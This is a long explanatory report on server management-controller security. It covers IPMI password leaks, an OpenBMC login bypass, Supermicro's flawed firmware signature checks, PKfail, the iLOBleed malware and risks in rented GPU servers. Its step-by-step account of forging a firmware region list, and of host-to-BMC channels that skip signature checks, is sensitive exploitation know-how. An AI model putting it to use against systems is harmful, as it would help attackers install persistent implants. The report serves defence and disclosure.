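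Owners can make the leaked code useless for guessing by setting a longer random password, without waiting for manufacturers to act. If each character can be a capital letter, small letter or digit, 16 random characters give 62¹⁶, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸, possibilities. At 4 × 10¹⁰ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or 38 billion years. With 80,000 GPUs instead of eight, it would still take nearly 4 million years. IPMI 2.0 allows passwords of up to 20 characters.

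Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service, at 84 organisations, that still had their factory password. He searched only for passwords in the simpler of HPE's two formats, eight digits, so the real number is probably higher. All but six were on internal networks. Of the 694, 269 were running the last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4, so their owners had kept up with updates but had not changed the password. Most of the 694 were in blades, thin servers that share a chassis. Administrators usually set these up through the chassis without logging in to each controller.

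### What Moore found in the code

Lava measured an old weakness, while Moore spent the summer of 2026 looking for new ones and presented his findings at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in August. His firm, runZero, sells tools for finding devices on a network, so it gains from publicity about overlooked devices. He collected 282 versions of firmware from 40 vendors, used language models to help read the code, and tested the promising leads in emulators or on real machines.

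Moore ended up with 123 confirmed vulnerabilities, from which he drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. He rated 9 as critical and 14 as high. Most require a valid login, but he found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that give an attacker without a password administrator rights. He had nine physical servers from two vendors to test on, so much of the rest depends on emulation and reading code.

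The same kinds of mistake recur across vendors:

- **Steps out of order.** The BMC should refuse step 4 of the login if step 2 never happened. Some controllers carry on and check the caller against whatever an earlier session left in memory, or against blank values. The effect resembles a clerk who compares a visitor's signature with whichever card is lying on the desk.
- **Protection that the sender can switch off.** The two sides agree to encrypt their messages and protect them against alteration. But each message also carries a label, written by its sender, that marks it as protected or unprotected, and the BMC accepts unprotected ones anyway. Moore found this mistake in three vendors' separate code. It resembles the MegaRAC flaw, where the BMC also relied on something the sender had written.
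- **Built-in keys and passwords.** A key inside the firmware is the same on every unit that runs it, and anyone who unpacks the firmware can read it. Moore counted 13,669 devices whose private key for encrypted connections was available in this way.
- **Unchecked lengths.** Code trusts a length supplied by the caller, the same kind of mistake as the EDK II flaw.

Moore gave one login module to eight language models and compared their findings with a list of twelve weaknesses he had checked by hand. All eight models found six of the weaknesses, including the 2013 leak, and two others each appeared in only one model's findings. Most of the leads from the wider project were wrong, and sorting them took much of the effort. The bulk of the work took Moore about a month, and an attacker with the same publicly available firmware could repeat it in about the same time.

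### The flaw in OpenBMC

The most consequential finding is a login flaw in the open-source firmware OpenBMC. When a caller makes an invalid request during login, OpenBMC's IPMI code can check the caller against a default key written into the program instead of the user's password. The key is public, like the rest of the code, so an attacker can pass the check as any user.

According to Network World, the companies that use this code include Intel, Google, Supermicro (in its newest generation of servers) and NVIDIA (in its BlueField DPUs). Moore also names Dell and the Chinese server maker H3C. An operator that builds its own version can avoid this flaw by leaving IPMI out. Buyers of finished products have to find out whether the maker included IPMI and left it on.

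It was the second flaw of this kind. In 2021 Google's security researchers found that specially made IPMI messages could bypass OpenBMC's login and give full control of the system. That flaw, which Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* records for version 2.9, scored 10.0 for severity. The OpenBMC developers fixed it, but the second flaw remained in the same part of the code. Although anyone can read OpenBMC's source, nobody reported it for about five years.

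### Why the counts differ

Reports of Moore's talks give different figures because they cover different groups of devices and different kinds of vulnerability. Network World mentions about 51,000 exposed devices, of which 21% are easy to break into. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, which follows Ars Technica, gives 86,000 exposed devices, of which 54% are vulnerable.

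| Where the figure appears | Devices counted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Lava's survey | 36,872 internet addresses that answered IPMI | 67% gave out password material |
| Network World | About 51,000 internet devices that answered IPMI | 23,000 to 25,000 gave out password material |
| Moore at DEF CON | All management devices found on the internet, about 125,000 | 21% were easy to break into, up from 8% before his findings |
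| TechRadar | 86,000 BMCs on the internet, whatever protocol they use | 54% had at least one of the flaws, including those that need a login |
| TechRadar | More than 120,000 BMCs inside company networks | 29% had at least one critical flaw |

The 21% is therefore a share of about 125,000 devices, not of the 51,000. It covers devices with factory or weak passwords, or with a flaw that lets an attacker in without a password, and leaves out most of those that only leak a code. The 125,000 appears to include the decoys that Moore's scanner identified, so the share among real devices would be higher. The share rose from 8% to 21% because researchers learned more about devices that had not changed.

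Moore's figures for internal networks are worse. Among runZero's customers, 72,996 devices answered IPMI and 61,817 (85%) gave out password material. Moore suspects that attackers and owners have already weeded out many of the weakest devices on the public internet. runZero's customers may not be typical, but companies that buy a scanner probably pay more attention to security than average. The internal figures matter more for a data centre once an intruder has broken into any machine that can reach the controllers.

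### What the makers have done

Lava notified Supermicro in June 2026. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible with current GPUs, repeated its advice to change factory passwords during setup, and said it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware. Owners of servers already in use would still have to change the passwords themselves.

The flaws Moore found are ordinary programming errors that makers can patch, but owners have had trouble finding out whether a fix has been made. At DEF CON he withheld his catalogue of bugs while vendors prepared fixes. On 15 September Moore's firm disclosed the critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. On 23 September runZero's *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) described a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 controller that let a user gain complete control of the controller's operating system. runZero had come across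 the flaw during Moore's project, but it already had a 2024 CVE number.

In early December, runZero was still promising in its public notice to release details of individual flaws as it concluded talks with each vendor. Until runZero publishes them, owners can install updates but can't check whether they fix the undisclosed flaws.

Like AMI's fixes, those for OpenBMC have to reach customers through each maker. For example, IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* provides new firmware for its Power servers to fix a different OpenBMC flaw, which could let a user with read-only access to settings become an administrator.

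Moore released a free scanner, OOBscan, in August. Network World reports that it tries the new bypass techniques automatically. Owners can use it to find their vulnerable controllers before the makers publish anything, but attackers can use it to find them too. As with Eclypsium's MegaRAC demonstration, the benefit depends on whether owners act before attackers do.

### Which defences work

Keeping BMCs off the internet does the most good for the least effort. It needs no patch and also protects against undiscovered flaws. In its security guide, Supermicro calls the standard IPMI code weak and tells owners to block its port, UDP 623, on unsecured networks, allow only known addresses, and put controllers on a separate network behind a firewall. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks and is independent of the server makers, gave similar advice in July 2026.

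Blocking that one port leaves the web interface reachable, so owners need to protect both. Separating the management network also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside it. Moore therefore recommends giving each controller its own small network where possible, which is similar to Babkin's rule that controllers should never contact one another. Cloudflare, which runs its own data centres, separates management traffic as standard practice but still checks and patches BMC firmware. When it asked its supplier Quanta about earlier BMC flaws, it found that some of its servers had vulnerable firmware.

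Using Redfish with IPMI switched off removes the password leak and most of the flaws Moore reported in his IPMI work. Redfish has had serious flaws too, including the MegaRAC login bypass. Moore also found five flaws in web interfaces, one of which can be exploited without a login. Network World advises owners to block IPMI on the network as well as in the controller's settings.

Some operators can't switch IPMI off yet because their software depends on it. For example, Ironic, the part of OpenStack's cloud software that sets up physical servers, can control them through IPMI. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) reported that a malicious user with permission to install a server through Ironic could send arbitrary IPMI commands to that server's BMC. Operators would have to move such tools to Redfish before switching IPMI off.

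Long random passwords defeat guessing, and Moore suggests an unusual user name as well. The password should also be different on every machine, because IPMI makes a BMC store its password in recoverable form. An intruder who takes over one controller can read the password there, however long it is, and try it on the others. An owner who replaces the unique factory passwords with a single strong one for the whole fleet makes guessing harder but makes it easier for an intruder to move from one machine to the next. None of this helps against the OpenBMC flaw, because the vulnerable code never checks the user's password.

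The 2023 guidance from the NSA and CISA covers most of these measures and still makes sense, but by itself it does not require anyone outside government to act. In the same month, CISA issued a directive giving US federal agencies 14 days to deal with management interfaces exposed to the internet. The directive does not bind private companies that rent out GPUs.

### Why so many controllers are still exposed

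Some controllers are exposed to the internet by accident. If a controller that shares the host's network port loses its settings, it may request an address from the network that port is plugged into and receive a public one. Moore said at DEF CON that this is usually how controllers end up on the internet.

The owner may never notice. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that administrators often configure a BMC once and then forget it. Justin Beals of Strike Graph, another security company, said BMCs rarely appear in the scans and inventories that security teams use. No update can remove the IPMI weakness, which may make this worse because many teams organise their work around installing updates.

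Warnings have helped somewhat. DIVD (2022), a Dutch group of volunteers who look for vulnerable systems, began notifying owners about the weakness in December 2022 and repeated its worldwide scan a month later. A university census in 2013 had found about 100,000 exposed controllers, according to Moore, more than twice as many as Lava found answering IPMI in 2026. The number has probably fallen, but the methods differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain. GPUs have made password guessing faster, and a server full of them is worth far more to an intruder than a typical server of 2013. Moore found some machines with a million dollars of GPU hardware behind a web login that had no password.

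Changing what makers ship has worked better than advising owners. California's law ended Supermicro's shared password for every buyer of a new server, including those who never read a security guide. Makers could likewise sell servers with IPMI off and a 16-character random password on the sticker. Buyers whose tools need IPMI would have to turn it on, so they would know it was on.

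## Supermicro firmware updates: a signature check that took three fixes

A BMC should accept new firmware only if the maker has signed it, even when an administrator is installing it. If that check doesn't work, an intruder who briefly has an administrator's password can install altered firmware and keep control after the owner changes the password.

Supermicro needed three rounds of patches between January 2025 and January 2026 to correct a design error in its signature check, because researchers got past the first two. According to Help Net Security, Supermicro made most of the controllers that answered Lava's survey, and its servers are common in GPU installations. Supermicro lists more than 120 affected boards and chassis modules in its last advisory on the error, including the H13DSG-OM, a board for AMD's MI300X accelerators.

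Most of the public account comes from Binarly, a US company that sells software for finding firmware flaws. Supermicro confirmed the four flaws that Binarly reported, and Binarly published firmware files that demonstrate them, so the evidence goes beyond Binarly's own claims.

### How a BMC checks an update

To update a Supermicro BMC, an administrator uploads one image file with the new contents of the BMC's memory chip. The image's main regions are the bootloader (a small program that starts first and loads the rest), the kernel (the core of the BMC's operating system) and a file system with the other programs. Binarly's *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the three steps that follow.

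1. The BMC takes the maker's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded image.
2. It reads a list of the image's regions, which is also in the uploaded image. It joins the signed regions end to end and computes one hash of the result.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash. If it does, the BMC installs the image.

The BMC needs a list like this because the signature does not cover the whole image. For example, the maker leaves the space reserved for settings unsigned. The weak point is step 2, because whoever prepares the file also writes the list of what the BMC will check. The cryptography is strong, with a 4,096-bit key and SHA-512, a longer version of SHA-256, and none of the attacks on the check broke either.

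In a toy version, an image has four regions that hold numbers. Region 1 is the list, and the number 5 there means "hash regions 1, 2 and 3". Region 2 holds the startup program, 12, region 3 holds the operating system, 8, and region 4 is empty. The maker signs the hash of the sequence 5, 12, 8.

An attacker wants the BMC to run a 9 in region 3. Changing that number alone fails, because the BMC would hash 5, 12, 9 instead of 5, 12, 8. The attacker therefore also copies the genuine 5 and 8 into the empty region 4 and changes the list to 6, so that the BMC hashes the first number in region 4, then region 2, then the second number in region 4.

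| Region | Genuine image | Forged image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of what to hash | 5 | 6 |
| 2. Startup program | 12 | 12 |
| 3. Operating system | 8 | 9 |
| 4. Spare space | empty | 5, 8 |
| **Sequence the BMC hashes** | 5, 12, 8 | 5, 12, 8 |

The signature is valid for both images, so the BMC installs the forged one and then runs the contents of region 3, which is now the attacker's 9. A longer key or a better hash function would make no difference, because the BMC correctly hashes genuine content that it never runs.

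Alexander Tereshkin, one of the two NVIDIA researchers behind the *Breaking BMC* talk, found this error, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237. The same advisory covered two places in the update code that did not limit input length. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reconstructs the attack on one board, whose image had about 2.6 megabytes of unused space after the file system. In an emulator, the BMC accepted the altered image and ran Binarly's program at startup. Binarly then scanned its collection of Supermicro firmware and found the three flaws in hundreds of products.

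### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's boards store the list in different ways. On some, the BMC searches the image for the list and uses the first one it finds. On others, the list has a fixed position and includes only signed regions. Binarly tested one board of each kind, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, which is why two pairs of flaws followed the original.

| Flaw | Disclosed | How the BMC finds the list | What the check still allowed |
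|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | Searches for it | Any list, with the genuine content anywhere |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Searches for it | One very long entry holding all the genuine content |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Fixed position | Any list, with the genuine content anywhere |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | Searches for it | A list that the BMC did not hash |
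| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | Fixed position | A list of which the BMC hashed one byte |

The first fix allowed list entries to start only at approved positions and only certain regions to count as signed. In the toy example, this would stop the attacker from pointing to region 4. But the BMC still used the first list it found, and the fix did not limit how long a region could be. Binarly's researchers put a forged list ahead of the genuine one. Its single entry had an approved name and starting position, and was long enough to hold all the genuine signed content, one piece after another. The BMC hashed that content, found that the signature matched, and installed an image in which the researchers had replaced the real bootloader.

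Binarly needed no new technique to bypass the check on the X13SEM-F. Supermicro had listed this board in January 2025 as fixed from firmware version 01.03.38, but Binarly found that version 01.03.47 accepted a forged list without any restriction. The January repair may have covered only the two length errors on this board, and owners who followed the advisory would have had no way of knowing this.

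In the second round, Supermicro required the list to be at one particular position and to include an entry covering that position. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, interpreted this as an attempt to block forged lists. The fix failed because the entry did not have to cover the whole list. On the X12STW-F, a one-byte entry marked as unsigned was enough, so the BMC hashed none of the list it was using. Supermicro had also removed the first round's restrictions, so the researchers could again store genuine content anywhere. On the X13SEM-F, the one-byte entry had to count as signed, but the rest of the genuine list could be elsewhere. Binarly reported both bypasses on 16 October 2025, one month after Supermicro disclosed the September flaws.

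The January 2026 fix closes this gap. On the X12STW-F, the list must now include an entry for itself, at the right position and full length and marked as signed, so any change to the list changes the hash. In the toy example, the BMC would have to hash the 6 in region 1, and the signature would no longer match. On the X13SEM-F, signed regions can start only at the beginning of the image or at the spot that holds the signature. Since an image can't exceed 64 megabytes, this leaves no room to keep genuine copies of the important regions while altering the originals.

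Ivanov concludes that the fix for the X12STW-F blocks all attacks that rearrange regions, including untried ones. This fix justifies more confidence than the earlier ones because it ties the whole list to the signature, while they ruled out particular forged lists.

Supermicro already had a simpler design in its X12STL-F board, which never had the error. Binarly found that the board's running firmware contains the positions of the regions to hash, and the uploaded image cannot change them.

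### Why the root of trust did not stop the attack

Many Supermicro boards have a second defence. Code built into the BMC's chip, known as the root of trust, checks the bootloader's signature each time the BMC starts. If the maker has switched on this check, a replaced bootloader should fail it.

On the X13SEM-F, however, Ivanov found that the checks stopped at the bootloader, which loaded the kernel without verifying it. He changed 512 bytes of the kernel, used a forged list to get the image accepted, and confirmed through the board's debugging pins that the altered kernel ran. CVE-2025-6198 thus defeats the root of trust by leaving the part that the chip checks intact and changing the part after it. CVE-2025-12007 has the same effect, whether or not the feature is on.

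Coverage varies by board. In 2024 Binarly described a different Supermicro board, the R12SPD-R, whose bootloader also checks the kernel and file system. On the X12STL-F, the root of trust was off even though the chip supports it, and Binarly could run its own firmware by rewriting the memory chip with external equipment. A buyer who sees "root of trust" in a specification therefore has to ask which stages it covers and whether it is on.

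The same caution applies to rollback protection, which should stop anyone from installing an old version with known flaws. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists it among the security features of its recent servers, but notes that some features do not apply to every product. Ivanov replaced version 01.04.15 on the X13SEM-F with the older 01.02.33.

### Binarly's remaining objections

The January 2026 fix blocks rollback only as a side effect, because older images have regions at positions that the new check doesn't allow. Their signatures are still valid, since Supermicro signed the new firmware with the same private key. Ivanov would prefer the company to rotate the key, which means signing with a new one and making the BMC reject the old one, so that old images would fail regardless of their layout. Relying on the layout check alone is risky because Supermicro removed one set of layout checks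 when it added the next.

Rotating the key is awkward, though, because a BMC can only check an upload with a key it already has. The first image to contain the new public key must therefore be signed with the old one, and owners who skip that version can't go straight to a later one. Supermicro already tells owners of some boards to install a transition version before January's fix, so some customers are already familiar with two-step updates.

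Ivanov also objected to where the new check runs. On the X13SEM-F, the earlier check ran in OP-TEE, a small protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system. Supermicro put the new restrictions in an ordinary software library, so an attacker with full control of the BMC's operating system could skip them. Ivanov could not work out why Supermicro did this, and the company addresses neither objection in its advisory. It says it has created corrected firmware and knows of no malicious use.

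Two later flaws have made the second objection more pressing. In June 2026 Supermicro credited CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, with finding that an administrator could make the BMC run commands by entering specially chosen characters in its e-mail settings. In July, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), Supermicro disclosed another flaw that lets an authorised user run code on the BMC (CVE-2026-3821).

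Several boards, including the B4SA1-CPU, are on both the June list and the list for CVE-2025-12007. If the check on such a board runs in the less protected place, and the injected commands run with full rights, an administrator's password may again be enough to install altered firmware. Binarly examined the location of the check on only one board, so nobody has shown this for the others. Installing the 2026 updates removes the two known routes to such an attack.

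### What an attacker needs

According to Binarly, to exploit any of the five flaws directly, an attacker must already have administrator rights in the BMC's web interface or on the host's operating system. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* also describes tricking an administrator into installing the forged image, which an attacker could do by replacing a file on a download site.

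Severity scores differ because the scorers made different assumptions about these conditions. Supermicro scored each of the last two flaws 7.2 and specified that the attacker needs high privileges. The Hacker News (2025) reported scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the September pair. According to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), CISA scored CVE-2025-12007 at 8.4, assuming an attacker with local access but no special rights.

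Needing administrator rights makes the attack harder, but the IPMI password leak and the login flaws that Moore found make those rights easier to get. Lava recovered the factory passwords of two servers at a GPU provider. Both had X13DEM boards, a model on Supermicro's list for CVE-2025-12007. If they had still been running older firmware, an intruder with those passwords could have installed a persistent implant.

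An intruder with administrator rights can already do nearly anything to the server, but the flaw also lets them stay after losing those rights. It matters more where the attacker has poisoned a download, because that attacker has no rights on the server and the signature check is the main defence. Binarly advises administrators to download firmware only from the maker's site and compare the file's hash with the published one. This catches a file altered on a mirror site, but not one altered by somebody who can also edit the page with the hash.

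Supermicro has reported no malicious use of any of the five flaws, and CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the public records. However, GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, reproduces a claim from the commercial feed KEVIntel that attackers have used CVE-2025-7937. The claim is listed with 70% confidence. The entry dates from 25 September 2025, a day after Binarly published its account and demonstration file. It lists no victim or incident and records that the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so it is weak evidence. But an attack on BMC firmware can easily go unnoticed.

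### iLOBleed: malware that stayed in a BMC

iLOBleed, the malware that hid in HP's management controllers, shows that attackers have put such persistence to use. When the security firm Amnpardaz found it, its operators had already decided to wipe the servers' disks and cover their tracks. A forum user, no_connection, in *Reminder to not expose iLO interfaces due to Implant.ARM.iLOBleed.a rootkit*, quotes the firm's report that the malware erased the drives repeatedly, at intervals. Amnpardaz suggested that the attackers wanted to destroy the data again after an administrator had reinstalled the system. Malware on the drives could not have done this, since it would have erased itself the first time.

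It faked firmware upgrades in the controller's web interface, but Hulshof notes in *DIVD-2021-00039* that the attackers had not copied the latest version of the interface, so an observant administrator could have noticed that the page looked out of date.

Amnpardaz is the only source for most of the technical detail. SecurityWeek noted that the firm said nothing about the victims except that they were in Iran, and that nobody knew who was behind the attacks, though their sophistication suggested a well-resourced group. HPE identified the flaw the malware relied on as CVE-2017-12542.

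iLOBleed did not use Supermicro's design error, and HPE's firmware is separate code. What it does establish is that someone considered a BMC worth the effort of writing durable malware, even when they had to rely on a flaw that was already public.

### PKfail: a sound check with a leaked key

A signature check can work correctly and still offer no protection if the wrong people have the private key. This happened with the host's Secure Boot, where the Platform Key is the top-level key. Anyone who has its private half can change the lists of approved and banned software.

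AMI supplied its boot firmware to device makers with a sample Platform Key whose certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST". In July 2024, Binarly disclosed that hundreds of products had shipped with the key because their makers had never replaced it, and named the problem PKfail. Binarly traces the first public report of test keys in finished products to 2016.

The private half of one such key had leaked by then. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the key was in a code repository that stayed public on GitHub from January to June 2023. An attacker with a copy could approve malicious startup software on every device that used the key. Matrosov and Pagani, of Binarly, examined 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found test keys in 10% of them, 22 different keys in all. The makers included Acer, Dell, Fujitsu,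 Gigabyte, HP, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Users of Binarly's free detector uploaded another 13,125 images, of which 1,380 (10.5%) had an untrusted key. The leaked key was the most common.

These are shares of firmware images, not of machines in use, but they show how one supplier's sample can end up in many brands, as AMI's MegaRAC code did.

The industry has largely stopped making the mistake. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no firmware from that year with the problem. Supermicro announced in July 2024 that it had fixed its products, and explained that AMI had generated the keys and supplied them as a reference example. The flaw was designated CVE-2024-8105 at the end of August. Affected machines already in service need an update or a new key. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, points owners to a tool from Microsoft and its partners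 that replaces the Platform Key.

Supermicro also had a test key in its BMC firmware. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) lists 28 boards on which the BMC's startup checks accept signatures from a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" as well as from the production key. The test key's certificate is valid for almost 50 years, and the production key's for 15. Supermicro denied that this was a vulnerability, saying that the BMC verifies the whole image with the production key before the test key is used, and that access to the test key is tightly restricted. Binarly agreed that the test key's private half had not leaked.

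A year later, CVE-2025-6198 weakened the first half of Supermicro's argument, because Binarly had bypassed the check of the whole image. The newest X13SEM-F firmware still accepted the test key in September 2025. If the key's private half leaks, an attacker who can bypass the update check could also sign an altered bootloader.

### Keys that owners can't replace

Rotating a signing key only helps if the device can accept the new one. Intel's Boot Guard, which verifies a host's boot firmware, relies on a hash that the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware. When private keys leaked from an Intel-based firmware project in 2022, from the computer maker MSI in 2023 and from the laptop maker Clevo in 2025, the affected machines could not switch to new ones. Matrosov and Pagani therefore recommend hardware security modules, which sign files without letting anyone copy the private key.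 They found that some firms had stored private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords.

Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates is an example of planned rotation. It issued new certificates in 2023 to replace those from 2011, which expired in June 2026, so both sets could be in use for about three years. Supermicro released boot firmware updates that support the new certificates. Devices that rely only on the old ones no longer receive security updates for the Windows startup software.

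## Rented GPU servers: how one customer can reach the provider or the next customer

An attacker needs administrator rights on the server to get past Supermicro's update check. An outsider has to steal those rights, but a customer who rents a whole server gets them as part of the service. The designers of most server hardware assumed that the administrator and the owner were the same person or worked for the same company.

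### Two ways to rent GPUs

A bare-metal tenant has full control of its server's operating system, and no other customer's programs run there at the same time. Its separation from other customers depends on the network around the server and on how the provider cleans the server between tenants. Eclypsium compares these servers to second-hand hardware that may have had dozens of owners.

The cheaper arrangement is a container on a shared machine. A container holds a program and the files it needs, and Linux gives it a restricted view of the machine's files, processes and devices. The tenant supplies the container as a file called an image. Every container on the machine uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let one tenant reach others who are using the machine at the same time.

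### Channels from the host to the BMC

IPMI defines several connections between the host and the BMC besides the internal link that attackers could impersonate in MegaRAC. Eclypsium describes these connections as having no sessions and therefore no login. Owners can use them, for example, to reset a forgotten BMC password from the host.

Moore lists three routes from the host to the BMC that require no BMC password: the standard IPMI connection, HPE's equivalent, and hardware bridges in some BMC chips. OpenBMC treats every command on the standard connection as an administrator's, so a program with full control of the host can add a BMC account, change a password or install firmware. OpenBMC has a filter that limits these commands, but the operator has to turn it on.

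A BMC can also reach the host, either by presenting it with a virtual drive to boot from or, on some models, by reading and writing its memory. An implant that one tenant leaves in the BMC could therefore spy on the next tenant.

When a tenant sends firmware through the internal connection, the signature check is the only barrier left. Eclypsium noted in 2019 that some BMCs did not check signatures, and the Supermicro flaws show how such a check can fail.

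### A way around the signature check

The hardware bridges in two BMC chips made by ASPEED, the AST2400 and AST2500, bypass the check. Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) reported in *CVE-2019-6260* that these bridges let the host read and write any address in the BMC's memory. ASPEED included them so that developers could recover a BMC whose firmware had failed, and several were on by default.

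A program with administrator rights on the host could copy the BMC's firmware, alter it and write it back, bypassing the update function that checks signatures. It could also replace the BMC's root password in memory, or stop the BMC until someone disconnected the mains power. The flaw affected OpenBMC and the firmware from AMI and Supermicro, because the bridges are in the chip that all three run on. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2019-6260*, confirms that the host had this access to the BMC.

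Firmware can switch the bridges off, but on one bridge the obvious setting blocked writes and still allowed reads, and closing it completely removed other functions that the host used. Some server designs relied on the bridges for legitimate purposes. OpenBMC's developers therefore left it to the maintainers of each server model to turn the fix on. Some servers also needed new host firmware.

Three years later, Eclypsium installed the latest firmware provided for a Quanta server, the QuantaGrid D52B, and found that it still lacked the fix for the flaw, which its finders had nicknamed "Pantsdown". Dark Reading's *Quanta Servers Caught With 'Pantsdown' BMC Vulnerability* (2022) noted that large cloud providers used the affected models.

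Cloudflare obtained a patch from Quanta and installed it on its affected BMCs. It also limits which programs on a host may contact the BMC, and logs BMC logins, power changes and firmware updates. The logs showed no malicious activity. The company decided to move to OpenBMC so it could build and patch the firmware itself.

Cloudflare can limit programs on the host because it chooses what runs there. A bare-metal provider can't, because a tenant with full control of the operating system can remove any restriction inside it. The provider has to close the channels in the BMC's settings or firmware, which the tenant doesn't control.

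In January 2024 NVIDIA disclosed a BMC flaw, CVE-2023-31029, in the DGX A100, an AI server two generations older than the B200. An attacker who could reach the BMC's remote-screen service over the network could corrupt its memory without logging in, and possibly run code there. NVIDIA released corrected firmware, as it did for the credentials flaw in the DGX H100, so both flaws now affect only machines whose owners have not updated. Some A100 servers are probably still for rent, since NVIDIA's current software for managing GPU clouds supports them.

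### The Cloudborne experiment

In 2018 Eclypsium tested whether a change to a rented server's BMC firmware would remain after the server was returned. It chose SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal service, because the logistics were simple and the hardware was easy to access, and noticed that the service used a type of Supermicro server Eclypsium already knew to be vulnerable. The researchers picked a data centre that seemed to have few machines of one type, to improve their chances of renting the same one again.

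Researchers rented a server, confirmed that its BMC had the newest firmware, and recorded its serial numbers. They then changed one bit of the firmware, inside a comment in a text file where it would have no effect, and installed the altered version. They also created an extra BMC account with administrator rights. After returning the server, they rented others from a different customer account until they got the same one back, which they identified by its serial number.

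IBM's cleaning had removed the extra account but not the altered bit. The BMC's logs had also survived, so a new tenant could read about the previous tenant's activity. The BMC's root password had not changed either, so a former tenant who had learned it could have used it against later customers.

The researchers tested one machine at one provider and did not install a working implant. But the experiment showed that IBM was not rewriting the firmware between customers, and a malicious change of the same kind would have survived as the harmless one did. Eclypsium noted that any customer could have made the change without hacking skills.

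Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM replied publicly on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published. According to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019), IBM said it now rewrote the firmware of every BMC, erased the logs and generated new passwords before passing a server to another customer. IBM also said it had found no sign of malicious use.

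IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3. Eclypsium's score better reflects the possible harm to a later tenant, because the BMC controls the whole server. IBM's rating makes more sense as a judgement of how likely an attack was, since an attacker renting from a large provider could not easily choose who would get the server next.

IBM's new procedure rewrites the firmware even on BMCs that report the newest version. The altered BMC in the experiment already had the newest version, so a cleaning process that updated only old versions would have skipped it. A rewrite works only if the old firmware can't interfere. iLOBleed faked firmware upgrades, so a provider needs either a way to write the memory chip without the BMC's help or a separate chip that checks the result.

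### What GPU providers do between tenants now

NVIDIA publishes NICo (NVIDIA Infra Controller), open-source software for companies that rent out bare-metal GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, NICo is designed to treat every host as untrustworthy and never to base security decisions on what the host reports about itself.

While a tenant has the server, NICo locks the boot firmware's settings and turns off communication from the host to the BMC. It also separates tenants' networks, using the DPU for ordinary Ethernet traffic because the tenant controls the host but not the DPU. NVIDIA's newer BlueField Astra design also gives the DPU control of the network cards that link GPU servers. NVIDIA says this prevents even a bare-metal tenant from tampering with the network's configuration.

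When the tenant leaves, NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* prescribes a cleaning sequence:

- NICo erases the drives and checks that the server has a request in place to overwrite its memory.
- It resets the InfiniBand cards, which link GPU servers at high speed.
- It clears the TPM, a security chip that stores keys and measurements, on servers whose management interface supports this.
- It checks the integrity of the firmware again.
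- It removes the tenant's network settings, and doesn't report the server as released until the DPU confirms that it has left all the tenant's networks.

NICo also erases GPU memory, which may still contain a previous tenant's model weights.

These protections go well beyond what Eclypsium found at SoftLayer, but three of them depend on the operator or the hardware. Attestation is off by default. According to NVIDIA's *FAQs*, NICo can restrict the host's access to the BMC only on servers with suitable controls. Some operators also put the BMC and the host on the same network, and must then block traffic between the two themselves. NVIDIA's sequence includes a firmware check, whereas IBM promised to rewrite the firmware every time. If the check relies on a version number reported by the BMC, an implant could pass it.

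Moore reports that some bare-metal providers disable the standard IPMI connection from the host. He ranks doing so second among his recommendations to operators, after turning off IPMI on the network. Disabling the host connection doesn't close the ASPEED bridges, which need a separate fix.

It is unclear how many providers take all these precautions. For *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a talk at the DEF CON 33 conference in 2025, Demirkapi rented servers from bare-metal providers that specialise in machine learning. A summary of the talk lists a takeover of the BMC, backdoors in boot firmware and expansion cards that survived reinstalling the operating system, and a way to run code on another tenant's server. The last attack worked because the providers installed operating systems over an unencrypted network connection. Some providers also leave easier ways in, such as the factory passwords that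 Lava recovered.

A tenant can do little about this once the rental has started. The Register suggested first renting a test server to look for vulnerable firmware and see what remains after the server is returned, then rewriting the firmware of each new server where possible. The second suggestion should not work on a well-run service, because a tenant who can rewrite the firmware can also leave malicious code in it.

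### How a container gets access to a GPU

A container normally can't access the host's hardware. To use a GPU, it needs access to the device and to driver files that match the host's. When somebody starts a GPU container, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host that connects both to the container.

The helper needs high privileges, because an ordinary program can't change which parts of the machine are visible to another container. It runs before Linux has applied all of the container's restrictions. It also works on files from the tenant's image, so a privileged program on the provider's side handles untrusted input.

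Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, were studying AI services that run several customers' containers on the same GPU, to find out whether the GPU could leak one customer's data to another. They set that question aside when they saw how much the toolkit did with customers' files.

### Two escapes and an incomplete patch

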